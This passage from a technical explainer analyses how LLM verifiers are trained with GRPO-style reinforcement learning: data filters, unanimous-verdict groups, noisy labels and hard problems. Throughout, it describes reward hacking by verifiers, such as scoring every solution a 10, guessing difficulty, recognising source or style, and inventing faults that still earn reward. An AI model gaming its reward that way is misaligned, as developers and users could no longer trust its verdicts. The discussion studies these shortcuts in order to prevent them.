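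The two explanations only partly overlap. If a judge's scale just shifted from problem to problem, *a*(*x*) would change, but the best solution would still score highest and be chosen. In the example, *b*(*x*, *s*) was instead too small or too coarse to separate the solutions. A judge trained to guess difficulty would also have this weakness, but these models had it without such training.

### What paired training adds

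Singh and colleagues also jointly trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to judge them in pairs. They trained a second copy the same way, except that it judged one program at a time. Each model then wrote 16 programs per problem and selected one using the judging method it had learned. The pairwise model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on one set of LiveCodeBench problems (53.9% against 47.4%), 6.8 points higher on a later set and 7.3 points higher on CodeContests.

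Better judging explains only part of these gains. The pairwise model also wrote better programs, which put it about 6 points ahead on CodeContests before any selection. It then made 32 comparisons per problem, while the other model scored each of its 16 programs once. Comparisons had helped even the untrained models, so part of the remaining lead may come from the selection method rather than the training.

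The training reward does not fully remove the incentive to ignore the solutions either. Singh and colleagues did not reward the judge for naming the better program. They rescaled each of its two scores to a value *v* between 0 and 1 and compared it with the label *y*, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for the pair is the average of

1 − |*v* − *y*| if |*v* − *y*| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

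Because each score is rewarded separately, *a*(*x*) does not cancel. The rule for choosing pairs requires at least one correct program, so both may be correct. Suppose the model writes three correct programs and one wrong one. All six possible pairs satisfy the rule, and three of them contain only correct programs. A judge that gives every program a 10, without even recognising difficulty, earns the full reward on those three pairs and half the reward on the others, an average of 0.75.

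The cut-off at 0.2 prevents another shortcut by giving no reward for scores in the middle of the scale. Without it, a judge could score every program near the middle and always earn about half the reward. Singh and colleagues found that judges drifted towards such safe scores, which don't show which program is better.

Requiring a correct program in every pair stops the model from writing empty programs that are easy to reject, which would in effect let it create its own never-solved problems. Requiring a wrong program as well would exclude problems that the model always solves, and a judge that gave every program a 10 would then earn only 0.5.

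## When all of the verifier's own verdicts agree

The mixed-problem filter is easy to confuse with a filter on the verifier's own verdicts. In GRPO, the verifier judges each solution several times, and if all those verdicts earn the same reward, the group has no effect on training, so some developers drop it. The mixed-problem filter also discards whatever is all right or all wrong, but it applies to the solutions to a problem, and its purpose is to keep the verifier from learning to guess difficulty instead of finding errors.

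| | Mixed-problem filter | Verdict filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The solver's solutions to one problem | The verifier's verdicts on one solution |
| What it drops | Problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong | Solutions on which every verdict earns the same reward |
| Purpose | To make guessing difficulty pay less | To avoid spending computation on examples that give no gradient |

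Either filter can keep a solution that the other drops. Suppose the solver gets a problem right in 8 of 16 attempts, and one of the wrong solutions contains an obvious slip. The mixed-problem filter keeps the problem, but if the verifier rejects that solution in all eight of its responses, the verdict filter drops the solution. On another problem, all 16 solutions may be correct, but one may use an unusual method, so the verifier accepts it in only five of its eight responses. The verdict filter keeps that solution, but the mixed-problem filter drops the whole problem.

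The verdict filter therefore cannot replace the mixed-problem filter. On a problem that the solver always gets right, the verdicts disagree until the verifier has learned to accept any solution to a problem that looks that easy. The verdict filter drops the problem only after the verifier has learned this shortcut.

Unanimous verdicts can also prevent training from correcting a shortcut. If a verifier is so confident in its guess about a problem that it always gives the same verdict on it, all of its verdicts are wrong on exactly the solutions that contradict the guess. In the 100-problem example, the guesser misjudges 200 solutions, and none of them would provide a training signal for GRPO.

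### How agreement removes the gradient

Suppose *k* of the *G* verdicts on a solution are right, with rewards of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The standard deviation of the rewards is

*σ* = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*.

When the verdicts are unanimous, *σ* is zero and each reward equals the group's mean, so every GRPO advantage is zero. (Trainers add a tiny constant to *σ* to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

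Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show what happens in between. For a group with both right and wrong verdicts, the update from one solution is

*σ* × (average gradient of the right responses − average gradient of the wrong responses),

where a response's gradient is the direction that would make it more probable. With eight verdicts, *σ* is 0.50 when they split evenly and 0.33 when one disagrees with the other seven. A single dissenting verdict therefore gives the update two thirds of the weight of an even split. Bay and Yearick describe *σ* as the size of the update, but the difference between the two averages also varies in length, so *σ* is only one factor.

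If the verifier judges a particular solution correctly with probability *q*, and its verdicts are independent, then

P(unanimous) = *qᴳ* + (1 − *q*)*ᴳ*.

This probability has the same formula as the probability that the mixed-problem filter drops a problem, but with the verifier's success rate instead of the solver's. The table gives its value for three group sizes.

| Probability of a right verdict | 4 verdicts | 8 verdicts | 16 verdicts |
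|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

If a verifier is 90% accurate on every solution, about 66% of groups of four verdicts are unanimous. The share is higher if its accuracy averages 90% but varies between solutions. In the extreme case, the verifier is always right on nine solutions in ten and always wrong on the tenth, so every group is unanimous.

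Unanimous groups are common in practice too, at least when models learn to solve problems. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* reports that in an actual GRPO run with Qwen3-8B, also in groups of eight, the share of responses in unanimous groups rose from about 60% to more than 80%.

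### Replacing the unanimous groups

Unanimous groups take up space in the batch without contributing to the update. As a model improves, fewer groups contribute, and the update becomes noisier. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by *dynamic sampling*. The algorithm generates 16 responses to each prompt, discards every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, and draws new prompts until it has a full batch of 512.

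If a share *u* of groups is unanimous, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − *u*) times as many groups on average. This multiple grows as the verifier improves. With four verdicts per solution, a verifier that is right 90% of the time on every solution needs 2.9 times as many groups, and one that is right 99% of the time needs about 25 times as many.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives a different formula, 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) − 1, for the average number of responses needed when the same prompt is sampled until it has produced both a success and a failure. This comes to about 10 when *q* is 0.9. But DAPO drops a unanimous prompt and tries another, so it doesn't keep sampling a prompt that the model almost always gets right. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* also points out that published training curves are usually plotted against updates, although dynamic sampling may require five times as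 many rounds of generation as updates.

Yu and colleagues argue that the extra generation need not slow training much. When a trainer has to wait for the longest responses in a batch, those responses account for most of the generation time, and extra short ones add little. This holds only if the hardware has spare capacity during the wait, and it applies to elapsed time, not the number of tokens generated. In their run, the model reached the same accuracy in fewer updates and less time.

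### Verifiers whose verdicts converged

Xiong and colleagues had this problem when training StepWiser, even though they had already applied the mixed-problem filter. In their first runs, the judge's responses quickly became less varied, especially with the 7-billion-parameter model. Its four responses to a prompt then all ended in the same verdict, so the gradients were zero and performance stopped improving after about 200 steps.

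Even the finished judge, trained for 800 steps, correctly judged only 59% of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench, so some of the unanimous verdicts during the stall were probably wrong. Training gave the judge no signal to correct them.

In response, Xiong and colleagues adopted a change to GRPO's clipping that Yu and colleagues had introduced, called *clip-higher*. Clipping normally stops an update from raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted, because its limit of 1.08 is above the maximum probability of 1. As a result, likely tokens can quickly become near-certain, and unlikely ones are slow to recover. Clip-higher raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower limit at 20%.

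If the probability of the correct verdict on a solution has fallen to 1%, it would take about 22 rounds to reach 50% when growing by 20% per round, and about 16 when growing by 28%. But the probability can grow only when the verifier samples that verdict, and a group of four would include it only 4% of the time. Clip-higher can therefore slow the loss of variety, but it cannot produce a gradient from a group whose verdicts already agree. Xiong and colleagues do not compare runs with and without clip-higher, and they also balanced the labels, which removes another reason for the judge to settle on one verdict.

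Larger groups are another option. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 90% success rate needs 36 responses to produce 95% of the expected update from a very large group, while a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11. By the same formula, a group of four produces only about half of the very large group's update at a 90% success rate.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) check mathematical proofs with two models. One proposes possible errors in a proof, and the other, the validator, decides whether a proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Before training the validator with GRPO, they sampled five verdicts on each example and dropped the example if all five were right. This filter would remove 59% of the examples that the validator gets right 90% of the time, and 95% of those it gets right 99% of the time.

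Unlike DAPO, they kept examples on which every verdict was wrong. Such an example may give no gradient at first, but after training on other examples, the validator can start to get it right occasionally. The example may also be the only evidence against a shortcut, although it may instead be mislabeled. The rule uses only the verdicts, so it does not require a problem to have both sound and flawed solutions.

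A single check before training cannot catch examples whose verdicts become unanimous as the validator improves. Nie and colleagues later trained on groups of eight verdicts, and any group that became unanimous produced no update. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, their system rejected 89.6% of flawed solutions after training, up from 70.4% before, with at most 5% of sound solutions wrongly rejected. But they did not train a validator on the unfiltered examples, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed.

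### What agreement can explain about Heimdall

Shi and Jin's unfiltered verifier fell behind Heimdall, but unanimous verdicts cannot be the reason. Shi and Jin used PPO, which takes its baseline from a value network instead of from other verdicts on the same solution. If eight verdicts on a solution are all correct, each still has a positive advantage unless the value network predicted a reward of exactly 1.

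A good value network has a similar but milder effect. With rewards of +1 and −1, a verifier that is right with probability *q* earns 2*q* − 1 on average. If the network predicts this before the verifier starts writing, a right verdict has an advantage of 2(1 − *q*) and a wrong one has −2*q*. The average size of the advantage is then

*q* × 2(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*) × 2*q* = 4*q*(1 − *q*).

This is 0.75 when the verifier is right 75% of the time, but only 0.04 when it is right 99% of the time. A verifier that is nearly always right on uniform problems would therefore learn very little from them, whether it guesses difficulty or checks carefully. This makes it more plausible that Shi and Jin's unfiltered verifier lagged simply because uniform problems took up room in its batches.

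*Single-stream Policy Optimization* gives a rough idea of how mild the effect is. Its method subtracts a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt from the reward, and this estimate serves the same purpose as a value network's prediction. As the estimates improved, more responses had advantages within 0.02 of zero, but their share stayed far below the share of GRPO's responses that fell in unanimous groups. But the model in that test was learning to solve problems with a Python interpreter, and a value network may predict less accurately than a running estimate.

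### Evidence from training solvers

Neither StepWiser nor the proof-checking work tested the verdict filter on its own, so the evidence comes from training solvers. The largest gain is in *DAPO*, which added five techniques to GRPO one after another. The first four raised average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 42% for a model trained from Qwen2.5-32B, and the fifth, dynamic sampling, raised it to 50%. No other technique added as much. But the result comes from 30 problems, and because dynamic sampling came last, the table doesn't show what it would do without the others.

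In *Cost-Aware Learning*, Mohri, Globerson and colleagues (2026) found no such gain with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, although they trained it on the DAPO dataset. Average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 71.2% with plain GRPO and 70.6% when they discarded unanimous groups and generated replacements. Accuracy on past AIME problems fell from 61.3% to 58.1%, while accuracy on the other three benchmarks barely changed. They therefore left the filter out of their experiments with larger models.

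Their own method also avoids unanimous groups, but without replacing them. After generating the responses, it selects which ones to use for the update, with a probability proportional to the size of the advantage divided by the square root of the length. It never selects responses with zero advantage. With plain GRPO, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average to 74.0%, but the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained only 0.5 and 0.3 points. The method also favours short responses, so even the larger gain may have little to do with unanimous groups.

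Removing groups gives a similarly mixed result. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, the method with a running estimate averaged 56.0% accuracy on five mathematics competitions, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. Its advantage was larger when the answer was chosen by majority vote over 32 responses, at 63.8% against 60.4%.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison. It gives each method the same amount of computation, counting every token generated in training, including those in discarded groups. On small Qwen3 models, dynamic sampling ended 1.8 percentage points below plain GRPO because it used much of its computation on groups it then discarded. *DAPO* did not hold the number of generated tokens equal, so the two results are compatible.

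Singh, Chen and colleagues also tried to avoid generating unanimous groups. A simple predictor used the model's hidden states to estimate its success rate on each of 24 candidate problems. The model then trained on the six problems with estimates closest to one half, plus two chosen at random. The estimates require only one pass over the problems and no extra responses. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, over more than 50 runs each. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same set of problems.

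The method raised the share of groups with both right and wrong responses by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting at the standard learning rate. The size of this increase did not predict the gain in accuracy, which suggests that the gains did not come from having fewer unanimous groups. A better predictor was whether the model failed on the candidate problems more often than it succeeded. Five of six tests planned in advance agreed with this rule. In two of them, the researchers aimed for problems with a predicted success rate of 25% instead of 50%, and the gain disappeared.

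Their explanation is that choosing problems with a success rate near one half helps when it moves training towards easier problems. If the model already succeeds on most candidates, it moves training towards harder ones. Even where the method helped, it mostly gave training a faster start. For Qwen3-0.6B, a lead of 1.9 points shrank to 0.5 when training ran twice as long, and doubling the learning rate of plain GRPO worked just as well.

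If this rule holds for verifiers as it does for these small solvers, choosing solutions on which the verdicts disagree would rarely improve accuracy. A solver can start with a success rate near zero, but a verifier that guesses at random is right half the time, and training soon takes it above that. A set like the one Nie and colleagues used might be an exception, because dropping the examples that the validator always gets right leaves a set on which its success rate is lower.

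## What is lost with the discarded problems and how to replace it

The mixed-problem filter discards every problem that the solver never got right in its sampled attempts. People often need a verifier most on these problems, because the solver is unreliable on them and a rare correct solution is easy to miss among the wrong ones. A verifier trained without them gets little practice on hard problems, but keeping them unchanged would not help, since the verifier could earn full reward on them by rejecting every solution.

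### How verifiers do on hard problems

Shi and Jin give a small example from AIME 2025, where four of the 30 problems each had only one correct solution among the solver's 256. Heimdall found the correct solution for one of these problems and missed it for the other three. A problem with a pass rate of 1 in 256 has only a 6% chance of surviving a filter based on 16 attempts, so Heimdall probably trained on few problems like these.

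The filter may not have caused the misses, though. All three problems involved spatial reasoning, which Shi and Jin say is a weakness of the model they started from. Their selection rule had little effect either. With 64 verdicts per solution, its penalty on an answer that only one solution reached was about 0.015, while the average verdict ranges from 0 to 1. On each miss, Heimdall must have scored some wrong answer about as high as the correct one, or higher.

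*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. One verifier in the review, which judged responses without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong responses it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. These figures show that a verifier has difficulty with hard problems and strong solvers, but they don't show that training on harder problems would fix its errors.

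Experiments on solvers give mixed hints. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate solutions to programming problems. The model scored 6 percentage points higher when 40% of the training problems were hard and 20% easy than when the proportions were reversed, even though some of the solutions failed up to 40% of their tests. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead. They got better results with 862 problems that the solver solved only some of the time than with 6,922 that also included problems it always or never solved.

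The two results are compatible, because a model can imitate a solution to a hard problem but gets no signal from GRPO when all its own attempts fail. A verifier does get a signal from an unsolved problem, but that signal favours rejecting every solution.

### Problems that only look unsolved

Discarding some of these problems loses nothing, because the solver did solve them and the label is wrong. The recheck of about 255,000 labels for *HSRM* changed 7,788 of them, 7,650 from "wrong" to "correct". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because the checker mishandled the language, format or notation.

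Such mistakes often affect every solution to a problem. If a checker cannot read the reference answer, it may reject all sixteen solutions, which makes the problem look impossible. Garg and colleagues found that Math-Verify, a program for comparing mathematical answers, reported a mismatch by default when it hit an internal error. In programming, the tests can be wrong. Gureja and colleagues had programmers write new tests for a sample of problems, and 49% of the programs that had failed model-written tests passed the tests written by junior programmers.

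Comparing answers more carefully does not help if the reference answer is wrong. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a check for this. The team sampled 16 solutions to each problem and dropped the problem if most of them agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. They reasoned that a capable model's consistent answer is more likely to be right than a reference that contradicts it.

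But agreement can also come from a shared mistake. Garg and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B and found that it tended to repeat the same wrong solution on problems it never solved, while its wrong solutions to easier problems varied more. They attribute the repetition to a bias in the model, whereas Mistral's team would attribute it to a faulty reference answer. We can't tell which is right from the answers alone, so a majority check may throw out some of the hard problems that a verifier most needs to practice on. Some of the repeated "wrong" solutions in Garg and colleagues' data may also be correct, since they describe one of their sources as noisy.

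The filter also catches only some wrong reference answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the model in training can produce from those it cannot. If the solver never reaches the wrong reference, the filter drops the problem. If the solver sometimes makes the same mistake as the reference, its answers appear to be a mix of right and wrong, and the problem stays in. Its labels are then reversed, so training rewards the verifier for accepting the mistaken answer and rejecting the right one.

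Other problems go unsolved because the solver runs out of tokens. Lu and colleagues tested the model gpt-oss-120b on a set from which they had removed most of the easy problems. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, it failed all eight attempts on 33.1% of the problems. With a limit of 64,000, that share fell to 10.6%.

None of these sources reports what share of unsolved problems have faulty reference answers. The share could be large even if faulty answers are rare overall. Suppose a solver fails on 6% of all problems, and 2% of all problems have a faulty reference answer that the solver never matches. A third of the unsolved problems would then have faulty reference answers.

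### When correct solutions are rare

On hard problems, a verifier also meets a different mix of labels from the one it trained on. If it accepts a share *a* of correct solutions and a share *b* of wrong ones, and a share *π* of all solutions are correct, then

share of acceptances that are right = *aπ* / (*aπ* + *b*(1 − *π*)).

A judge that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones is right in 90% of its acceptances when half the solutions are correct. If only one in twenty is correct, then out of 1,000 solutions the judge accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 45 of its 140 acceptances (32%) are right. The table extends this calculation. Its last column gives the number of accepted solutions a person would have to read for each correct one, which Nie and colleagues use to measure the workload of expert review.

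| Correct solutions | Acceptances that are right | Accepted solutions per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 5 | 69% | 1.4 |
| 1 in 20 | 32% | 3.1 |
| 1 in 256 | 3% | 29 |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row, and only the share of correct solutions changes. When one solution in twenty is correct, the judge would have to accept about 0.5% of wrong solutions, instead of 10%, for 90% of its acceptances to be right. Training on balanced labels does little to encourage such strictness, because false acceptances and false rejections are penalized equally. The table also rests on the optimistic assumption that the judge stays as accurate on hard problems. If it rejected 49% of correct solutions, like the verifier in Gupta and Joshi's review, only 21% of its acceptances would be right in the one-in-twenty case.

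A developer can partly adjust for this after training by changing how many votes it takes to reject a solution. Nie and colleagues set this threshold using 100 correct solutions to Putnam problems, aiming to reject no more than 5% of correct work. With this threshold, and before any training, their system rejected 2 of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 flawed ones on other Putnam problems. At those rates, if one solution in 20 were correct, an expert would read about 5.4 accepted solutions for each correct one, compared with 20 without a verifier.

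The same procedure failed when the model voted on whole solutions, because the only threshold that met the target accepted every solution. A threshold can only use differences that the verifier already detects between correct and wrong solutions.

### Why mixed problems become scarcer

With 16 attempts, a problem has a better than even chance of surviving the filter only if its pass rate is between about 4% and 96%. As a solver improves, pass rates rise and problems move above this range. Harder problems can replace them, but only while the collection still has enough.

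Large public collections are already running short of mixed problems for strong solvers. Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times. 12.2% were mixed, 6.3% were never solved, and 81.5% or so were always solved. The filter would discard about 13 always-solved problems for every never-solved one. At these rates, collecting 10,000 mixed problems requires testing about 82,000 problems and generating about 656,000 solutions.

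The labels also get worse as the solver improves. Suppose the answer checker wrongly rejects 3% of correct solutions. If the solver is right 60% of the time, about 4% of the solutions marked wrong are actually correct, but if the solver is right 98% of the time, about 60% are. A developer who keeps upgrading the solver without improving the checker will eventually train the verifier on "wrong" solutions that are mostly correct.

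### More attempts and other solvers

The simplest way to find a correct solution to a hard problem is to make more attempts. For a problem with a pass rate of 1 in 256, going from 16 attempts to 256 raises the chance of finding at least one correct solution from 6% to 63%, but generating them takes sixteen times as much compute. The result may still be a single correct solution and 255 wrong ones, many with the same mistake. If the developer then balances the labels within the problem, that one correct solution appears in training often enough for the verifier to memorise it.

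More attempts also make it more likely that a solver will match the reference answer by luck. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a solver that guessed at random would match it at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. The label would then mark a worthless solution as correct.

Lu and colleagues' figures suggest that allowing longer responses can also turn unsolved problems into mixed ones, though each attempt then uses more tokens. If a response still runs out of space, a verifier can reject it for having no final answer rather than for an error. Removing unfinished solutions before training avoids this.

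A stronger solver can solve problems that a weaker one would not solve even with more attempts. Mistral's team filtered their problems with Mistral Large 2, trained a better solver on the remaining problems, and then used that solver to filter the original set again. They did this because filtering with the first model alone would have discarded many hard problems as unsolvable. The two stages cut 501,000 problems to 38,000. Lu and colleagues found that changing the solver moved 32.3% of problems to a different category (never, sometimes or always solved), again on a set with most of the easy problems removed.

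Using several solvers takes more computation and, as with the Qwen team's mixed responses, can let a verifier infer the label from a solver's style. Balancing the labels within each problem does not remove this cue. Shi and Jin allow for data from several solvers in their description of Heimdall, though they trained it on data from one. When they tested it on solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had another model summarise the solutions first, because Gemini's frequent reflections on its own work might have confused the verifier.

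Rewriting all the training solutions in this way would make their styles more alike. But the rewriting model may correct an error or introduce one, so the labels would need checking again. Comparing correct and wrong solutions only when they come from the same solver is safer, but it brings back the original shortage for problems that one solver always solves and the other never does.

Hints could make some of the discarded problems usable. Lu and colleagues took 98 problems that stronger models could solve but gpt-oss-120b had failed in every attempt, without hitting its length limit. As a hint for each one, they gave it a simpler problem that used some of the same reasoning, with a worked solution. It then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. For verifier training, the same solver could write the wrong solutions without the hint and the correct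 ones with it. The method needs a stronger model to solve each problem and write the hint, and the correct solutions may borrow notation or methods from the example that the verifier could use to recognize them.

Lu and colleagues generated new problems from unsolved ones by breaking each into simpler parts, writing new versions of the parts and recombining them. This produced at least one suitable mixed problem for 74.7% of the problems they started from, compared with 43.8% when they asked a strong model directly for variations. Training gpt-oss-120b on the new problems raised its average score on eight mathematics benchmarks by 8.6 points, from 61.2 to 69.8. Training it on the best filtered subset of the original problems raised the score by 5.8 points. The researchers trained only solvers, so we don't know whether a verifier would gain as much.

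### Reference solutions and inserted errors

Competitions often publish official solutions, which can supply the missing correct examples at almost no cost. Experts would have to write solutions for other problems. But people write the official solutions, while the incorrect examples usually come from models, so a verifier can earn reward by recognising human prose.

One of Nie and colleagues' test sets, Putnam100, has this weakness. Its 50 correct solutions are official ones, while three language models wrote the 58 flawed ones. With at most 5% of correct solutions wrongly rejected, training increased the share of flawed solutions their system caught by 19 percentage points. Under the same limit, the share rose only from 58.0% to 62.3% on a set of research-level problems, and fell from 84.7% to 83.2% on Hard2Verify, where models wrote all the solutions.

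A verifier that had learned to recognise official solutions would show this pattern, at least if the Putnam training data were also split between official and model-written solutions. But the pattern could also arise because the system had trained on Putnam problems and so should do best on them. Nie and colleagues offer another possible reason, saying that the system's first stage, which proposes possible errors, left little room for improvement on Hard2Verify. Having a model rewrite the official solutions, or testing on correct solutions written by models, would help separate these explanations.

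The opposite approach starts from a correct solution and inserts an error. The two versions then share a style and differ only in the developer's edit. *FormalRx* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved, although it covers translations of mathematical statements into a formal language, not solutions. A language model produced 70,000 faulty translations from 17,000 correct ones. After about 14,000 of these failed to compile and a second model checked the labels of the rest, 52,521 remained. A compiler can't screen ordinary written solutions, so checking whether an edit makes a solution wrong would depend more on models or people.

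Inserted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. If an edit changes only one line, the following steps no longer fit, and a verifier can detect the inconsistency without checking the mathematics. Letting the solver continue from the inserted error would make the rest of the solution consistent, but the solver may correct the error, so the final answer would need a new label.

Even realistic errors may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a program to insert errors into multiplication exercises. For each of 100 exercises in which the model had made its own mistakes, the researchers drew 10,000 artificial errors. These included nearly all of the model's real errors, yet training on artificial errors did not teach the model to correct itself. Correcting one's own work is a different task from judging someone else's,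 but the result is a reason not to assume that realistic errors will teach a verifier to find mistakes.

### When the source gives away the label

Combining datasets can bring back the shortcut in another form. Nie and colleagues trained their validator, which judges proposed errors, on examples from four sources. The examples with a real error came from flawed solutions and the rest from correct ones, in proportions that varied widely from source to source.

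| Source | No serious error | Serious error | Share with a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 774 | 270 | 26% |
| IMO-GradingBench | 71 | 165 | 70% |
| ProofBench | 45 | 223 | 83% |
| Open Proof Corpus | 13 | 126 | 91% |
| All | 903 | 784 | 46% |

The set as a whole is nearly balanced, so always answering "no serious error" would be right 54% of the time. But a validator that recognised the source and gave that source's most common answer would be right on 1,288 of the 1,687 examples, or 76%. Recognising the source would be easy, because the prompt included grading instructions specific to each dataset.

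Nie and colleagues therefore balanced the labels within each source by drawing examples of the rarer kind more often. They drew no example more than three times as often as the least-drawn one in the same source. Without this limit, the 13 Open Proof Corpus examples with no serious error would each have appeared nearly ten times as often as the others, making them easy to memorise.

The limit leaves some imbalance. At three times the normal rate, the 13 examples count as 39 against 126, so "serious error" is still the right answer 76% of the time for that corpus. The figure for ProofBench is 62%, and the other two sources are fully balanced. If the more common kind in each source keeps its original weight, guessing from the source alone is right about 54% of the time over the whole set, down from 76%.

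Balancing by source, like balancing the whole set, still lets a validator guess if it recognises individual problems.

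## Whether the verifier finds the error or only gives the right verdict

Shi and Jin expect the contrast between correct and wrong solutions to the same problem to teach a verifier where solutions go wrong. But two such solutions can also differ in length, style and final answer. Neither the mixed-problem filter nor balancing the labels within each problem removes these cues.

### Cues that survive the filter

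A solver that gets stuck may try one approach after another, which makes its wrong solutions longer than its correct ones. Suppose 70% of the correct solutions to each problem are shorter than a typical length for that problem, and 70% of the wrong ones are longer. A verifier that accepts only solutions shorter than that length is then right 70% of the time on a perfectly balanced training set, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.70, without checking any of the steps.

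Failed solutions can also be the shorter ones, and on two problems Bulut found that they were much shorter. It is unclear how well length usually predicts whether a solution is correct. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote solutions to olympiad-level problems. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps and got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right, but this compares different solvers rather than one solver's attempts at the same problem.

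A verifier can also reach the right verdict by judging style instead of correctness. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two judgements of the same pair of responses that both favored the better response. One pointed out a conversion error in the worse response. The other accepted the wrong result as correct and favored the better response largely for its presentation.

A verifier can also solve the problem itself and compare final answers. *Variation in Verification* linked this habit to false rejections on hard problems. The shortcut can earn more reward than checking the steps, because the labels also come from comparing final answers. Suppose half the solutions in a set have the right answer, and a tenth of those contain a faulty step. A verifier that checks every step perfectly will reject the faulty solutions, which are labeled correct, and score 95%, while one that always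 solves the problem correctly will score 100%.

Pairing solutions of similar length from the same solver weakens length and style cues, but training still rewards re-solving the problem as long as the labels depend only on final answers. A verifier that re-solves problems can be useful, but only on those it can solve, and it can't show which step to fix.

The reward depends only on the verdict, so a verifier that relies on a cue, such as how hard the problem looks, loses reward only when the cue leads to a wrong verdict. Training therefore reinforces whichever method gives the most accurate verdicts, and the verifier will learn to check the steps only if no easier method is as accurate.

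### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) measured how often models reject a flawed proof for the wrong reasons. Experts with PhD-level training checked 888 proofs written by language models, marked the errors and explained them. Eleven models then judged the same proofs and were scored once on their verdicts alone and once on whether their explanations also agreed with the experts'. Another language model compared the explanations, and its assessments matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

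On average, the models rejected 57.5% of the flawed proofs, but only 45.2% with an explanation that agreed with the experts'. About one in five of their correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the figures were 73.3% and 55.1%, so about one in four of its correct rejections had this problem. On sound proofs, where there is no fatal error to find, requiring a good explanation made almost no difference. These were general-purpose models, so the results don't show what the mixed-problem filter does.

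A judge can also take its verdict from another model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that when the judge, gpt-oss, could read opening statements from both a critic and the model proposing an answer, it took shortcuts even when its verdict was right.

One remedy is to reward the explanation as well as the verdict. Shao and colleagues, whose proof verifier could earn full reward while inventing faults, trained a second model to check its reviews. This *meta-verifier* learned from experts' scores to assess whether the faults in a review exist and justify the grade. The verifier's reward then became

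(correct format) × (accuracy of the grade) × (quality of the review).

A correct grade based on invented faults now receives little or no reward. The average quality score of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the grades stayed as accurate as before, so two verifiers can be equally accurate but differ in how sound their reasons are. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality scores, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reviews that the meta-verifier scores highly.

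Kong and colleagues trained the same 35-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward and tested it on 94 held-out proofs. Before training, the model rejected 51.6% of the flawed proofs. It rejected 67.3% after training with a reward for verdicts alone, and 72.1% when the reward also covered the explanation. The two trained verifiers accepted about the same share of sound proofs (65.5% and 66.1%). Rewarding explanations seems to have improved the verdicts too, but a gap of five points is small for so few proofs.

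### Scoring the location of the error

ProcessBench, the benchmark that Xiong and colleagues used for StepWiser, tests whether a verifier can locate errors. A verifier gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the first wrong step. The benchmark can also score models that only give each step a probability of being valid. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does this by counting the first step with a probability below 0.5 as the model's answer.

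Strong models do well on ProcessBench. *GPRM* (2026) lists average scores of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, both 2024 OpenAI models. *Hard2Verify* is more difficult. Its 200 solutions contain 1,860 steps, and 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, where comparing final answers doesn't help. A step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong.

Pandit and colleagues scored verifiers on whether they judged the whole solution correctly and on whether they found the first error. In the whole-solution test, a verifier rejects a solution if it marks any step as wrong, so it can correctly reject a flawed solution even when the step it marked is sound. Both scores in the table are harmonic means, as on ProcessBench.

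| Verifier | Verdict on the whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
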